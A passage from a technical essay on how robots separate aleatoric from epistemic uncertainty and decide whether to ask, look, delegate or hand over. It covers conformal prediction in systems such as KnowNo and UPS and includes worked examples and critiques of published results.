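3. Each kind has its own remedy. The robot should ask or look again when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and hand over when epistemic uncertainty is high.
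4. The robot can tell the two kinds apart before it has to act.

If all four were true, the reasoning agent would need only two numbers to choose a route, but ambiguity and hidden objects complicate the choice.

### What "irreducible" leaves out

Textbooks define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that information cannot remove. Ambiguity and occlusion do not fit this definition, because a robot asks about an ambiguous request or looks behind a box precisely to get information that removes the doubt.

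The contradiction arises because the textbook definition treats the model's inputs as fixed. For a robot, these are typically the camera image and the wording of the request. Suppose two cups are on the table and someone says "bring me the cup". A thousand more recordings of this scene might show that people want each cup about half the time, but they would not reveal which one this person wants, so more examples of the same kind cannot reduce the uncertainty.

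An answer from the person is a different sort of information because it adds a feature to the robot's input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely once you measure a second. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. If $X$ is the image and the request, $Y$ is the cup the person wants, and $Z$ is the answer to the robot's question, then $H(Y \mid X)$ is 1 bit and $H(Y \mid X, Z)$ is 0. The same calculation holds for a hidden cup, with a second camera view as $Z$.

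*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the roll of a die is deterministic given enough microscopic information, so uncertainty about the outcome is aleatoric only for models that leave that information out.

The structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. For a routing decision, the natural counterpart is to call an uncertainty epistemic if the robot can act to reduce it. The uncertainty in an ambiguous request is then epistemic for a robot that can ask for clarification and aleatoric for one that cannot, even if the request and the scene are the same.

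A new view can also add uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more training data. A robot that leans over the box may see the cup clearly, but from an angle that is rare in its policy's training data. It may also find a second cup, which makes a previously clear request ambiguous.

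### Which data would help with an unfamiliar task

Textbooks classify uncertainty about an unfamiliar task as reducible, but reducing it usually means collecting demonstrations and retraining the policy, which a robot cannot do while someone waits for a cup. In the few minutes available for a routing decision, the robot can often remove doubts that textbooks classify as irreducible.

More time would not always help either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction that can be illustrated with jars. A policy trains only on ordinary jars and opens half of them, purely by chance. A new type of jar has a lid that the policy can either always open or never open, with equal probability. The training jars carry no information about which is true. After ten ordinary jars or ten million, the probability that the policy can open the new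 type is still 50%, but one attempt on a new jar would show whether it can.

The full bit of uncertainty about the new jar is epistemic under the entropy formula, because knowing the truth about its lid would remove all doubt. But none of it is epistemic under the common definition, which counts only the uncertainty that more training data removes. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition.

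Young's solution is to attach reducibility to a pair, an uncertainty and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted ways to collect data. The epistemic uncertainty that no permitted plan can remove is

$$\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\mathcal{A}} = \inf_{a \in \mathcal{A},\; k} \; \mathbb{E}\, I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n, Z^a_{1:k})$$

Here $J$ is the hidden fact (how the new lid behaves), $Y_\star$ is the outcome in question, $D_n$ is the data so far, $Z^a_{1:k}$ is what $k$ further observations under plan $a$ would add, and $I$ is mutual information. This quantity is 1 bit if $\mathcal{A}$ contains only further tries at ordinary jars, and 0 if it also includes one try at a new jar. Young therefore divides uncertainty into aleatoric, *sample-reducible* epistemic, which more of the same data removes, and *mechanism-reducible* epistemic, which only a different source of data removes.

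A few examples of the new jar in a large dataset may not be enough. In a version with some noise, Young shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the share of the data that comes from the new type. If one demonstration in 10,000 involves the new jar, a robot trained on 1,000 demonstrations learns almost nothing about it.

The formula also shows why ambiguity and occlusion are so hard to classify. Whoever applies it chooses what $J$ includes. Doubts about what the person wants and where the cup is are epistemic if $J$ includes those unknowns, but aleatoric if it covers only the policy's parameters.

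### The same numbers with opposite labels

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that serve the customers of a simulated shop and airline. At each step, the agent can act, ask the customer a question, or check facts such as the state of a booking. A customer who asks for a "later" flight has to explain what "later" means, but the agent should look up the ticket number itself.

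To choose, the system generates five possible readings of the customer's goal. It samples four candidate actions for each reading, pools the distinct ones, and calculates how probable each action is under each reading. It then applies the same decomposition as above, with readings of the goal in place of models. Li and colleagues call the disagreement between readings aleatoric and the average entropy within readings epistemic, which reverses the usual labels. If the aleatoric score is above a threshold, the agent asks the customer. If only the epistemic score is above its threshold, the agent checks the facts.

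In the earlier request for a cup, the robot should certainly fetch the green cup if the person means that one, and the blue cup if they mean the blue one. These two confident, opposite predictions give the same numbers as the new tool in the table. The standard formula counts this one bit of uncertainty as epistemic, while Li and colleagues count it as aleatoric. If the person clearly wants the green cup but it could be on either side of a box, every reading of the goal gives equal probability to reaching left and reaching right. The numbers then match those for the wet plate, so the standard formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric, while Li and colleagues count it as epistemic.

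They acknowledge this and describe their terms as operational labels for the source of the missing information. The distinction is useful in practice because an agent that asks the user about every doubt would usually be asking the wrong source. They used GPT-5.5 to classify 19,022 steps from earlier runs of such agents, then checked its labels by hand. Of the uncertain points, 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. The proportions may be very different in a kitchen, where a robot has no database of cups to consult.

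The scheme also relies on the facts being available somewhere. If a wet plate slips half the time, the average entropy is high, and the system would search for evidence that does not exist.

Methods also disagree about what unfamiliar observations indicate. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a robot's current readings lie from those recorded in normal operation, and treats a large distance as aleatoric uncertainty, a sign of noisy sensors. Many other detectors treat such a distance as epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a family of methods that estimate how common an input is in the training data and use rarity as a proxy for ignorance. If an unfamiliar object produced unusual readings, *TRIAGE* would try to clean up the sensor data, while these methods would attribute the readings to a gap in the model's knowledge.

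The recommended responses differ as much as the definitions do.

| System | When aleatoric uncertainty is high | When epistemic uncertainty is high |
|---|---|---|
| *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* | Abstain | Consult the oracle |
| Li and colleagues | Ask the user | Check the facts |
| Kumar and colleagues | Recover a cleaner observation | Make smaller movements |

Each row may make sense for the system it describes, but an engineer who combined one row's definition of "aleatoric" with another row's response could build a robot that abandons a task when it should ask a question.

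### Telling the kinds apart in time

Li and colleagues also found that calculating the two quantities separately improved an agent's choices. On 240 airline-task steps they had not used to set the thresholds, their method achieved a macro-F1 score of 74% for choosing among acting, asking and checking. The same language model scored 54% when it chose directly from the history. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three choices equally.

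Task success improved much less. Averaged over the shop and the airline, the agent completed 28.2% of tasks with the calculated route, 25.8% with the directly chosen route, and 17.4% with no routing. On the airline tasks, an agent that checked facts but never asked the customer anything did as well as the full method (30.0% against 29.3%, a difference that means little with only 50 tasks).

The calculation is also slow. Five readings with four actions each require 30 model calls per decision. The agent took an average of 697 seconds per task when it ran the calculation at every step. Running it at every eighth step cut this to 401 seconds, but success fell from 28.2% to 19.6%. A delay that is acceptable in a booking system might be too long for a robot with oil on the hob. The thresholds also do not transfer between models. When Li and colleagues switched to another language model, success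 was 33.3% with the old thresholds and 37.0% with new ones.

A more basic weakness of measuring disagreement between models is that they can come to agree while epistemic uncertainty remains. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-jar problem, in which the correct answer for the new jar is either 90% or 10% and nothing in the data indicates which. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, as in the last row of the table above. The disagreement between the networks was 0.33 bits early in training but only 0.0005 bits by the end, because each network had learned to predict 50%, the best single guess given the data. The formula therefore classified almost all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. A robot relying on that estimate would ask what the person wants when it needs information about the jar instead.

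That result applies when training pushes every network towards the same best prediction. Young also analyses linear models that can fit a fixed dataset in many ways, which is closer to how engineers usually train such groups. There the variance between models for a new input $x$ is $\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the training inputs. The variance is zero for familiar inputs and positive for unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can still be useful for ranking cases. But doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance even though the robot has learned from the same data, so an engineer would need records of actual failures to choose a threshold.

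The distinction is even harder to draw in long tasks. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use "aleatoric" for randomness in an agent's environment and "epistemic" for the agent's own reasoning errors, such as a false memory. They argue that the two become entangled over many steps. Suppose a robot misreads a jar of salt as sugar and records "sugar found" in its notes. At the next step, it treats the note as fact and bases its plan on it. When the sauce tastes wrong, the problem seems to come from the kitchen, although the robot's misreading caused it.

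Their remedy is to have the agent write down how confident it is at each step and why, and keep those notes in memory. If confidence falls below a threshold, the agent reconsiders the step using its own explanation, and if that doesn't help, it rereads the full history. They tested this on simulated household tasks, comparing each run's lowest stated confidence with whether the run succeeded. The average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.255 for an ordinary agent to 0.093, and on a web-shopping benchmark it fell from 0.329 to 0.210.

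The method uses a single confidence score to trigger the second attempt, without calculating separate aleatoric and epistemic scores. A plain-language sentence guides that attempt and can be more specific than those two categories, for example "I did not check the label on the jar".

### Sorting by remedy

*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that the aleatoric and epistemic categories merge two questions: whether an uncertainty comes from the data or the model, and whether it can be reduced. For example, people who label training data often disagree. This uncertainty is in the data and so supposedly irreducible, but better guidelines can reduce it. The same could be true of robot demonstrations if half of the operators lift mugs by the handle and half by the rim.

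Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that remain because a model is of the wrong type, for example because the network is too small. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, reports that some researchers count these errors as aleatoric, since unlimited data would not remove them from such a model, while others count them as epistemic because a better type of model would remove them.

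*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends replacing the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It derives the measure of uncertainty from the decision to be made and the loss attached to each possible result. The table of losses for the three cups is a small example of this approach, and it doesn't require classifying the uncertainty as either type.

These criticisms greatly weaken the claims that ambiguity and occlusion are the same kind of uncertainty and that each kind has one remedy. They have much less force against the practical idea behind the rule, that a robot should respond to different doubts in different ways. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves consider the categories useful in practice. To route a decision, the robot should classify a doubt by which available action would most reduce its expected loss.

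Yuan and colleagues sort doubts roughly this way. Their robot acts when it is confident, asks a question when several actions fit the request (semantic ambiguity), and requests a person's intervention when the policy seems incapable (incapability). Each name indicates who or what could resolve the problem.

Sorting doubts by remedy is hard because the robot has to predict what asking a question or taking a look would achieve before trying it. It can get this wrong, just as it can misjudge its chance of success. But an engineer can check the prediction afterwards by recording whether the question or look changed the outcome, while there is no comparable test for whether a doubt was really aleatoric.

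### Six hard cases

| Case | Usual label | What could remove the doubt now | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking glass that the depth camera barely registers | Either | Perhaps another angle | Pause and look, then hand over if it is still unclear |
| Sugar in one of several closed cupboards | Aleatoric | Opening the doors, or being told | Look or ask |
| Wet plate that the policy drops half the time | Aleatoric | No look or question | Hand over |
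| "Grandma's bowl", a name only the family knows | Epistemic | A question | Ask |
| Cherry stoner that was not in the training data | Epistemic | A demonstration | Hand over |
| Request with two meanings, only one of which the policy can perform | Both | A question, in part | Ask, then delegate or hand over |

The wet plate and Grandma's bowl are the clearest evidence against pairing each kind of uncertainty with one remedy. Whether the plate slips is close to pure chance, yet the right response is the one the rule reserves for epistemic uncertainty. The bowl, like "kichwa", is a gap in knowledge, and the right response is to ask a question. Drying the plate first is also a remedy, though it adds no information.

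The robot's uncertainty about the glass could come from noisy sensing, from a policy trained on too few transparent objects, or from both. The robot does not need to determine which, as long as it can tell whether a second look has resolved the uncertainty. With the times from the cup example, a look takes 1 minute, a handover takes 10, and delegating a subtask with a 95% chance of success has an expected loss of 2.5 minutes. If $q$ is the chance that the look works, looking first has an expected loss of $1 + 2.5q + 10(1-q)$ minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes for an immediate handover when $q$ exceeds about 13%. If the robot's camera cannot detect glass from any angle, looking first only delays the handover by a minute.

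The cherry stoner, like Young's new jar, is unfamiliar to the robot, and more demonstrations with spoons may not help the policy use it. Handing the task to a person can get the cherries stoned and also provide training data for the policy, which is how Yuan and colleagues use people's interventions. But if the stoner works like a pair of tongs, the policy might succeed at the first attempt, and a robot that hands over everything new would interrupt people needlessly.

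In the last case, suppose that "put the block in the hole" could mean the left hole or the right one, but the policy can only put it in the left one. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the policy proposes several movements, a learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model picks the result that fits the request or chooses "none of the above". Every proposed movement would end at the left hole, so the right hole would not be among the options. The robot would ask only if "none of the above" remained plausible alongside the left hole. If the vision-language model were too confident, the robot would put the block in the left hole without asking, and the person would have no sign that the options had been limited to what the policy could do.

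Using the figures from the cup example, if the two meanings are equally likely, delegating at once has an expected loss of 26.25 minutes and handing over has a loss of 10, as with the awkward cup. If the robot spends two minutes asking, then delegates when the answer is "left" and hands over when it is "right", the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.25 minutes. Asking is the best option when the chance that the person means the left hole is between about 27% and 95%. Without asking, the robot should hand over below that range and delegate above it.

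## Asking about an ambiguous request with a known error rate

When two cups fit a request, a short question is the easiest way to find out which one the person wants, but the robot needs a rule for when a request is unclear enough to ask about. A simple rule is to ask when the model is not confident. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, describes planners that ask when their confidence scores for the top two options differ by less than a threshold the user chooses.

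The user of such a rule doesn't know how often the robot will get it wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Language models are often far too confident. *Conformal prediction* can give a known error rate even when a model's confidence is badly calibrated.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

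Conformal prediction produces a *prediction set*, the list of options that the robot cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

An engineer starts by collecting $N$ calibration cases, which are requests with known right answers. Each case gets a score

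$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in the right answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$. A score near 0 means the model favoured the right answer, and a score near 1 means it almost ruled it out. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error budget and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$. For each new request, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least $1 - \hat q$.

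With 80 calibration cases and an error budget of 15%, $81 \times 0.85 = 68.85$, so the threshold is the 69th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.62. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 38%. If the model gives 48% to the green cup, 45% to the blue cup and 7% to neither, both cups stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives 90% to the green cup, only that cup stays and the robot fetches it.

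The 69th score works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 80 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to land in any of 81 positions among them. It lands in the first 69 with probability 69/81, or 85.2%, and whenever it does, the right answer is in the set. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives right answers low confidence, which raises $\hat q$, enlarges the sets and makes the robot ask more often.

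The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and any particular 80 cases may be unrepresentative. The threshold set by the 69th smallest score has about a 1% chance of covering fewer than 75% of new requests. An engineer who wants to be 99% sure of covering 85% would have to use the 76th smallest score, which would make the prediction sets larger and lead the robot to ask more questions.

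### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to language-based robot planning with a system called KnowNo. In one example, a robot is asked to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If it guesses, it could choose the metal bowl and start a fire.

In KnowNo, a language model reads a description of the scene and the request, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters serve as confidence scores. Ren and colleagues chose this multiple-choice format because a longer sentence tends to get a lower probability, so a wordy description of a good plan would score badly. If the prediction set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise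 it shows the options to a person, who picks one.

The argument about ranks requires independent cases, but the steps of a task aren't independent, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as a single case and score it by the step at which the model was least confident in the right answer. If that step passes the threshold, so do all the others. This lets the robot apply the threshold one step at a time while the guarantee covers the complete task.

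Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a target. They adjusted that target so that both methods planned equally well in simulation and differed mainly in how often they asked for help.

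| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0 |

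KnowNo met its target for plans on both robots. It also met the target in a test without a physical robot, where Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E and avoided A and B. With GPT-3.5, 86% of requests led to a question, an increase you would expect when a worse model has to meet the same target.

In the kitchen, the robot's first choice was acceptable for 62% of requests, so at most 38% needed a question, but KnowNo asked about 67%. Some of the extra questions were reasonable, since a first choice can be right by luck. Still, a person who is asked about two out of three requests may prefer to do the task themselves. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by fine-tuning the language model to produce smaller prediction sets.

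In the kitchen experiments, the robot completed 76% of the tasks, 11 percentage points below the rate at which it chose a right plan. The 85% target applied to plans, not to completed tasks. KnowNo assumes that the low-level policy can execute any plan the language model picks, which Ren and colleagues name as part of their main limitation. The system doesn't estimate the policy's competence, so it may ask which bowl a person means without detecting that the gripper will drop either one.

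KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises this assumption and tries to generate questions that are easy to answer.

### Choosing among movements the policy can make

Yuan and colleagues' system, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), deals with the assumption about execution by choosing among movements that the low-level policy has proposed. For each phase of a task, such as grasping or placing, it works as follows:

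1. The low-level policy generates ten action sequences from the current camera images.
2. A *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after a given movement, imagines the outcome of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole".
4. The system merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above".
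5. A second vision-language model, the verifier, assigns a confidence to each option, and conformal prediction turns these into a prediction set.

A single action chunk is too short for the second step, because all ten movements still look alike after a fraction of a second. So Yuan and colleagues feed the last imagined image back to the policy, which generates the next chunk as if the robot were already there. They repeat this until the imagined movement covers the whole phase.

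If the set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot requests a correction, and a person steers the arm by remote control.

In an illustration from the paper, a policy has learned to put a block in either of the two back holes of a tabletop. These are the verifier's confidence scores for three requests:

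| Option | "Back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side" | "Front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to insert the block | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Back left hole | **83%** | **42%** | 5% |
| Back right hole | 7% | **39%** | 7% |
| None of the above | 5% | 15% | **87%** |
| Response | Execute | Ask | Request a correction |

Bold marks the options that would pass the 38% threshold from the earlier example. KnowNo could have listed "put the block in the front left hole" as a plan and chosen it with confidence. In UPS, no movement ends there, so the right answer is "none of the above".

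The two systems also differ in how they score requests with several acceptable answers. If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, KnowNo's set needs to include at least one of them. Yuan and colleagues want the set to include every acceptable answer, so they score each case by the one the verifier was least confident in. This makes the robot ask when it might otherwise guess.

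It also means that whoever labels the calibration cases decides whether a request is ambiguous or the person has no preference. Yuan and colleagues labelled 40 instructions ambiguous, including "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable". The person has already said that any bin will do, so a robot that asks which one interrupts them needlessly.

### Considering intentions before options

Suppose someone asks the robot to put the block in the hole on their dominant-hand side, and all ten proposed movements end in the right-hand hole. As in the earlier two-hole case, an overconfident verifier will pick one of these movements without asking, even though the person may be left-handed.

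Conformal prediction can compensate for this overconfidence, but only by lowering the bar for every option, which leads to needless questions. Yuan and colleagues instead change how the verifier arrives at its confidence:

$$P(y \mid \ell, \mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \ell, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the instruction, $\theta$ is a possible intention behind it, $\ell$ is the list of described outcomes and $y$ is an option. The verifier lists what the person might want, estimates how likely each intention is, and then scores the options separately for each one. The system adds up the results.

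Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier assigns a 50% probability to each handedness. If the person is right-handed, it assigns 95% to the right hole and 5% to "none". If the person is left-handed, the two percentages are swapped. Averaged over both cases, each option gets $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 50\%$. Both options pass the 38% threshold, so the robot asks.

This reduces overconfidence because the verifier estimates what the person wants from the instruction before it considers what the policy can do, so the left hole counts as a possible intention even though no movement reaches it. Asking the verifier to reason step by step before scoring the options worked less well. It often made the verifier overestimate ambiguity, and in some conditions the robot asked about nearly every request.

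The factorisation helps only if the verifier lists the right intentions, and in the simulated experiments its prompts gave it a lot of guidance. The prompt for listing intentions included the hint that ambiguity is often about an object's orientation, such as which way a handle faces, which was exactly the ambiguity in the task. Another prompt instructed the verifier to treat left- and right-handed people as equally likely. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method can handle a kind of ambiguity that engineers have foreseen, but weak evidence that it can handle kinds they haven't.

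### Results with cups, blocks and nuts

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on three tasks. In simulation, a robot arm placed a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. A real arm put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty", and in the third task inserted a table leg (the "block") into a left or right hole. The low-level policy for each task was trained on 100 or 120 demonstrations, split between the two outcomes. It used camera images but no instruction, so on its own it could not determine which outcome the person wanted.

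Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 task sequences, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones, using a target of 85%. They tested each task on 40 cases, split the same way. The table compares the policy alone, Forewarn (an earlier, uncalibrated verifier that picks a movement without asking questions), and UPS with questions. The figures are from the conference version of the paper.

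| Success rate | Policy alone | Uncalibrated verifier | UPS with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, clear request | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| Nut, ambiguous request | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| Cup, clear request | 35% | 80% | 85% |
| Cup, ambiguous request | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Block, clear request | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| Block, ambiguous request | 30% | 40% | 55% |

For clear requests, most of the improvement came from imagining ten movements and picking one, and calibration made little difference. For ambiguous requests, UPS did better than the uncalibrated verifier in every task. Each figure is based on only 20 trials, so the 15-point gains with the cup and the block amount to three trials each. The size of the larger gain with the nut is uncertain, because the preprint's appendix lists the uncalibrated verifier's success rate on that task as 0% instead of 25%.

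The appendix also breaks down what happened in the 40 cup trials, which is more informative for a routing decision than the success rate.

| Cup task, number of trials | Succeeded | Rightly sought help | Acted and failed | Sought help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated verifier | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| UPS with questions | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UPS after retraining | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

UPS cut the number of failed movements from ten to three. In about half of the cases where it avoided a failure, it completed the task, and in the rest it correctly classified the task as needing help. This is the best evidence in the study that calibration improves routing as well as task success.

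The last row shows the robot after Yuan and colleagues used people's corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the policy's movements. They kept the original policy unchanged and applied the adjustment to only half of the ten proposals, so that the robot would keep its existing skills. They then recalibrated the verifier, because the old threshold had been set for the policy without the adjustment.

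Retraining raised the number of successes from 30 to 34 out of 40 trials, and Yuan and colleagues take the resulting 85% success rate as support for their guarantee. But under the guarantee, a justified request for help is also a correct outcome. By that standard, the robot was right in 36 trials before retraining and 34 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. More notably, the retrained robot never asked for help at the point of failure, so all six of its failures were movements it had chosen with confidence.

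### How much human effort UPS saves

Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with two established ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot runs several copies of the policy and requests help when their outputs disagree. The table gives the average share of a movement's time steps that involved human input.

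| Intervention rate | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger needed the most human help in all three tasks. Its copies of the policy can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when all their grasps would succeed, and a person then takes over unnecessarily. UPS compares outcomes, so ten grasps that all end with the cup in the right bin count as one option.

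The comparison with HG-DAgger is less clear. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single time step because they consider answering easier than steering an arm. But a person needs several seconds to read and answer a question, far longer than one step of a robot's control loop, so the UPS figures are probably too low. A fairer count could reverse the order for the block, where the rates are 0.05 and 0.06. The HG-DAgger figures, though, leave out the time the person spends watching, which may be the larger burden in a home.

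Yuan and colleagues also argue that UPS collects better training data. They gave each method the same number of corrected movements, and the robot trained with UPS performed best on every task. But only that robot also had the world model and the verifier to choose among ten movements, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the data from the value of the verifier. HG-DAgger improved more from its own starting point, by 15 points on clear cup requests and 20 on ambiguous ones, compared with 5 and 15 for UPS. UPS had less room to improve, so this doesn't show that its data were worse.

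### What the 85% covers

UPS guarantees that the prediction set contains all the right options in at least 85% of cases. Several other conditions have to hold for this to mean that the robot does the right thing in 85% of cases.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predicted outcomes match what will really happen, and that the descriptions are correct and complete. They attribute the weaker results with the nut and the block to the world model's difficulty with precise contact.

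When a robot chooses the best of ten imagined movements, its world model's false predictions of success do more harm. Suppose only 5% of a policy's movements would insert the block, and the world model wrongly shows success for 10% of those that would fail. Out of 1,000 movements, 50 would succeed and 95 would only appear to. A robot that picks a movement because it appears to work would then succeed about a third of the time. Merging descriptions also hides how many of the ten movements appeared to work, because one apparent success produces the same option as nine. Conformal prediction cannot correct this, since the person who labels the calibration cases judges the same descriptions.

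New requests also have to resemble the calibration cases. In the real-robot experiments the resemblance was very close, because Yuan and colleagues drew the test instructions from the same list they had used for calibration, with new movements each time. In the simulation, they held back a third of the instructions for testing, but most were rewordings of the others. The results therefore show that the method works when its main assumption holds.

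In a home, that assumption fails whenever someone asks for something new. If 90% of requests are familiar and the sets cover 85% of them, but coverage drops to 30% for the other 10%, overall coverage only falls to 79.5%, even though the robot is wrong about most of the new requests. An engineer could recalibrate with examples of the new task, but would need to know the right answers and use other methods to detect that the task is new.

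Even for familiar requests, the 85% is an average over easy and hard cases, and the errors are concentrated in the requests the robot most needs to ask about. A promise of 85% for every possible request would be better, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that researchers have proved this impossible without further assumptions about the data. In the UPS calibration sets, all but three of the 40 clear cases scored below 0.5, and no ambiguous case could, because two right answers have to share 100% of the probability. Barring ties, eleven of the 80 scores lie above the threshold, which is the 69th score, and at most three of those can belong to clear requests. At least eight of the 40 ambiguous cases (20%) therefore fell outside the threshold, compared with at most three of the 40 clear ones (7.5%).

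When a request has more than two right answers, every option could fall below the confidence threshold. In the same scores, almost all the ambiguous cases fell between 0.5 and 0.7, so an option needs somewhere between 30% and 50% confidence to pass. If the person could equally well mean any of four cups on the table, each gets 25%, none passes, and the set is empty. KnowNo would ask, because it asks whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one option, but the published rules for UPS include no response to an empty set.

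An engineer also has to choose the allowed error rate. A single rate of 15% applies equally to misplacing a cup and putting a metal bowl in the microwave, although a robot should need to be surer when a failure would do more harm. *AmbiK* describes a later variant of KnowNo that accounts for the risk of each action.

### One movement plus "none of the above"

UPS asks a question whenever the set has more than one option, including when the only two options are a movement and "none of the above". These invented figures illustrate two different reasons this combination can arise. In both cases, the only successful movement available ends in the right hole.

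| | Unclear which hole | Clear request, doubtful insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person wants the right hole | 50% | 100% |
| "None" if they want the right hole | 5% | 50% |
| "None" if they want the left hole | 95% | Not applicable |
| "None" overall | 50% | 50% |
| Best response | Ask | Hand over |

The first case matches the earlier example, in which a request had two meanings and the policy could perform only one. Asking is useful there because the answer determines whether the robot should insert the block or request a correction.

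In the second case, the person has already said which hole they want, and the doubt is about whether the movement will work. Asking "Do you want it in the right hole?" gets the answer "yes", which adds nothing. UPS then rewrites the instruction and checks again, and it may well end up with the same two options and repeat the question. Worse, the rewritten instruction might slightly raise the verifier's confidence in the movement. "None" would then drop out of the set, and the robot would go ahead with an insertion that fails half the time. Using the figures from the cup example, the expected loss would be 25 minutes plus 2 for the question, compared with 10 for handing over at once.

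A robot therefore can't choose between asking and handing over based only on the number of options in its prediction set. Under the conditions above, the set is guaranteed to contain the right option. But it can also contain an unnecessary "none" or a movement that won't work, and the robot may then respond in the wrong way.

UPS already calculates most of what it needs to distinguish the two cases. It scores "none" separately for each intention, but the difference is lost when it adds the scores. An engineer could have the robot compare them first. If "none" is likely under one intention and unlikely under another, the answer to a clarifying question would change what the robot should do. If "none" is likely under every plausible intention, the robot should skip the question and hand the decision to a person.

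Another way is to test the wording of the request by itself. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) uses conformal prediction to label each instruction as ambiguous, not ambiguous or uncertain, based on 40 instructions labelled by hand. The robot can ask for clarification when the label is "ambiguous" or "uncertain". If a kitchen robot found the wording clear with this kind of check, a prediction set containing one movement and "none" would suggest a problem with the robot's competence.

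## Recognising a task the low-level policy cannot do

A robot may understand a request and still fail because its low-level policy lacks the skill. Low-level policies learn from data in which nearly every instruction comes with a movement that fulfils it, so there was little reason to expect them to stay still when given an instruction they cannot carry out. If they did, the reasoning agent could delegate everything and see what happened. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

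### Movement without a valid instruction

Jang and colleagues used a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm can do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate or turning on the stove. They ran each instruction from the same 200 starting arrangements with the same random seeds, so any difference in behaviour came from the instruction. They counted the robot as holding still only if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of its starting point for 300 steps.

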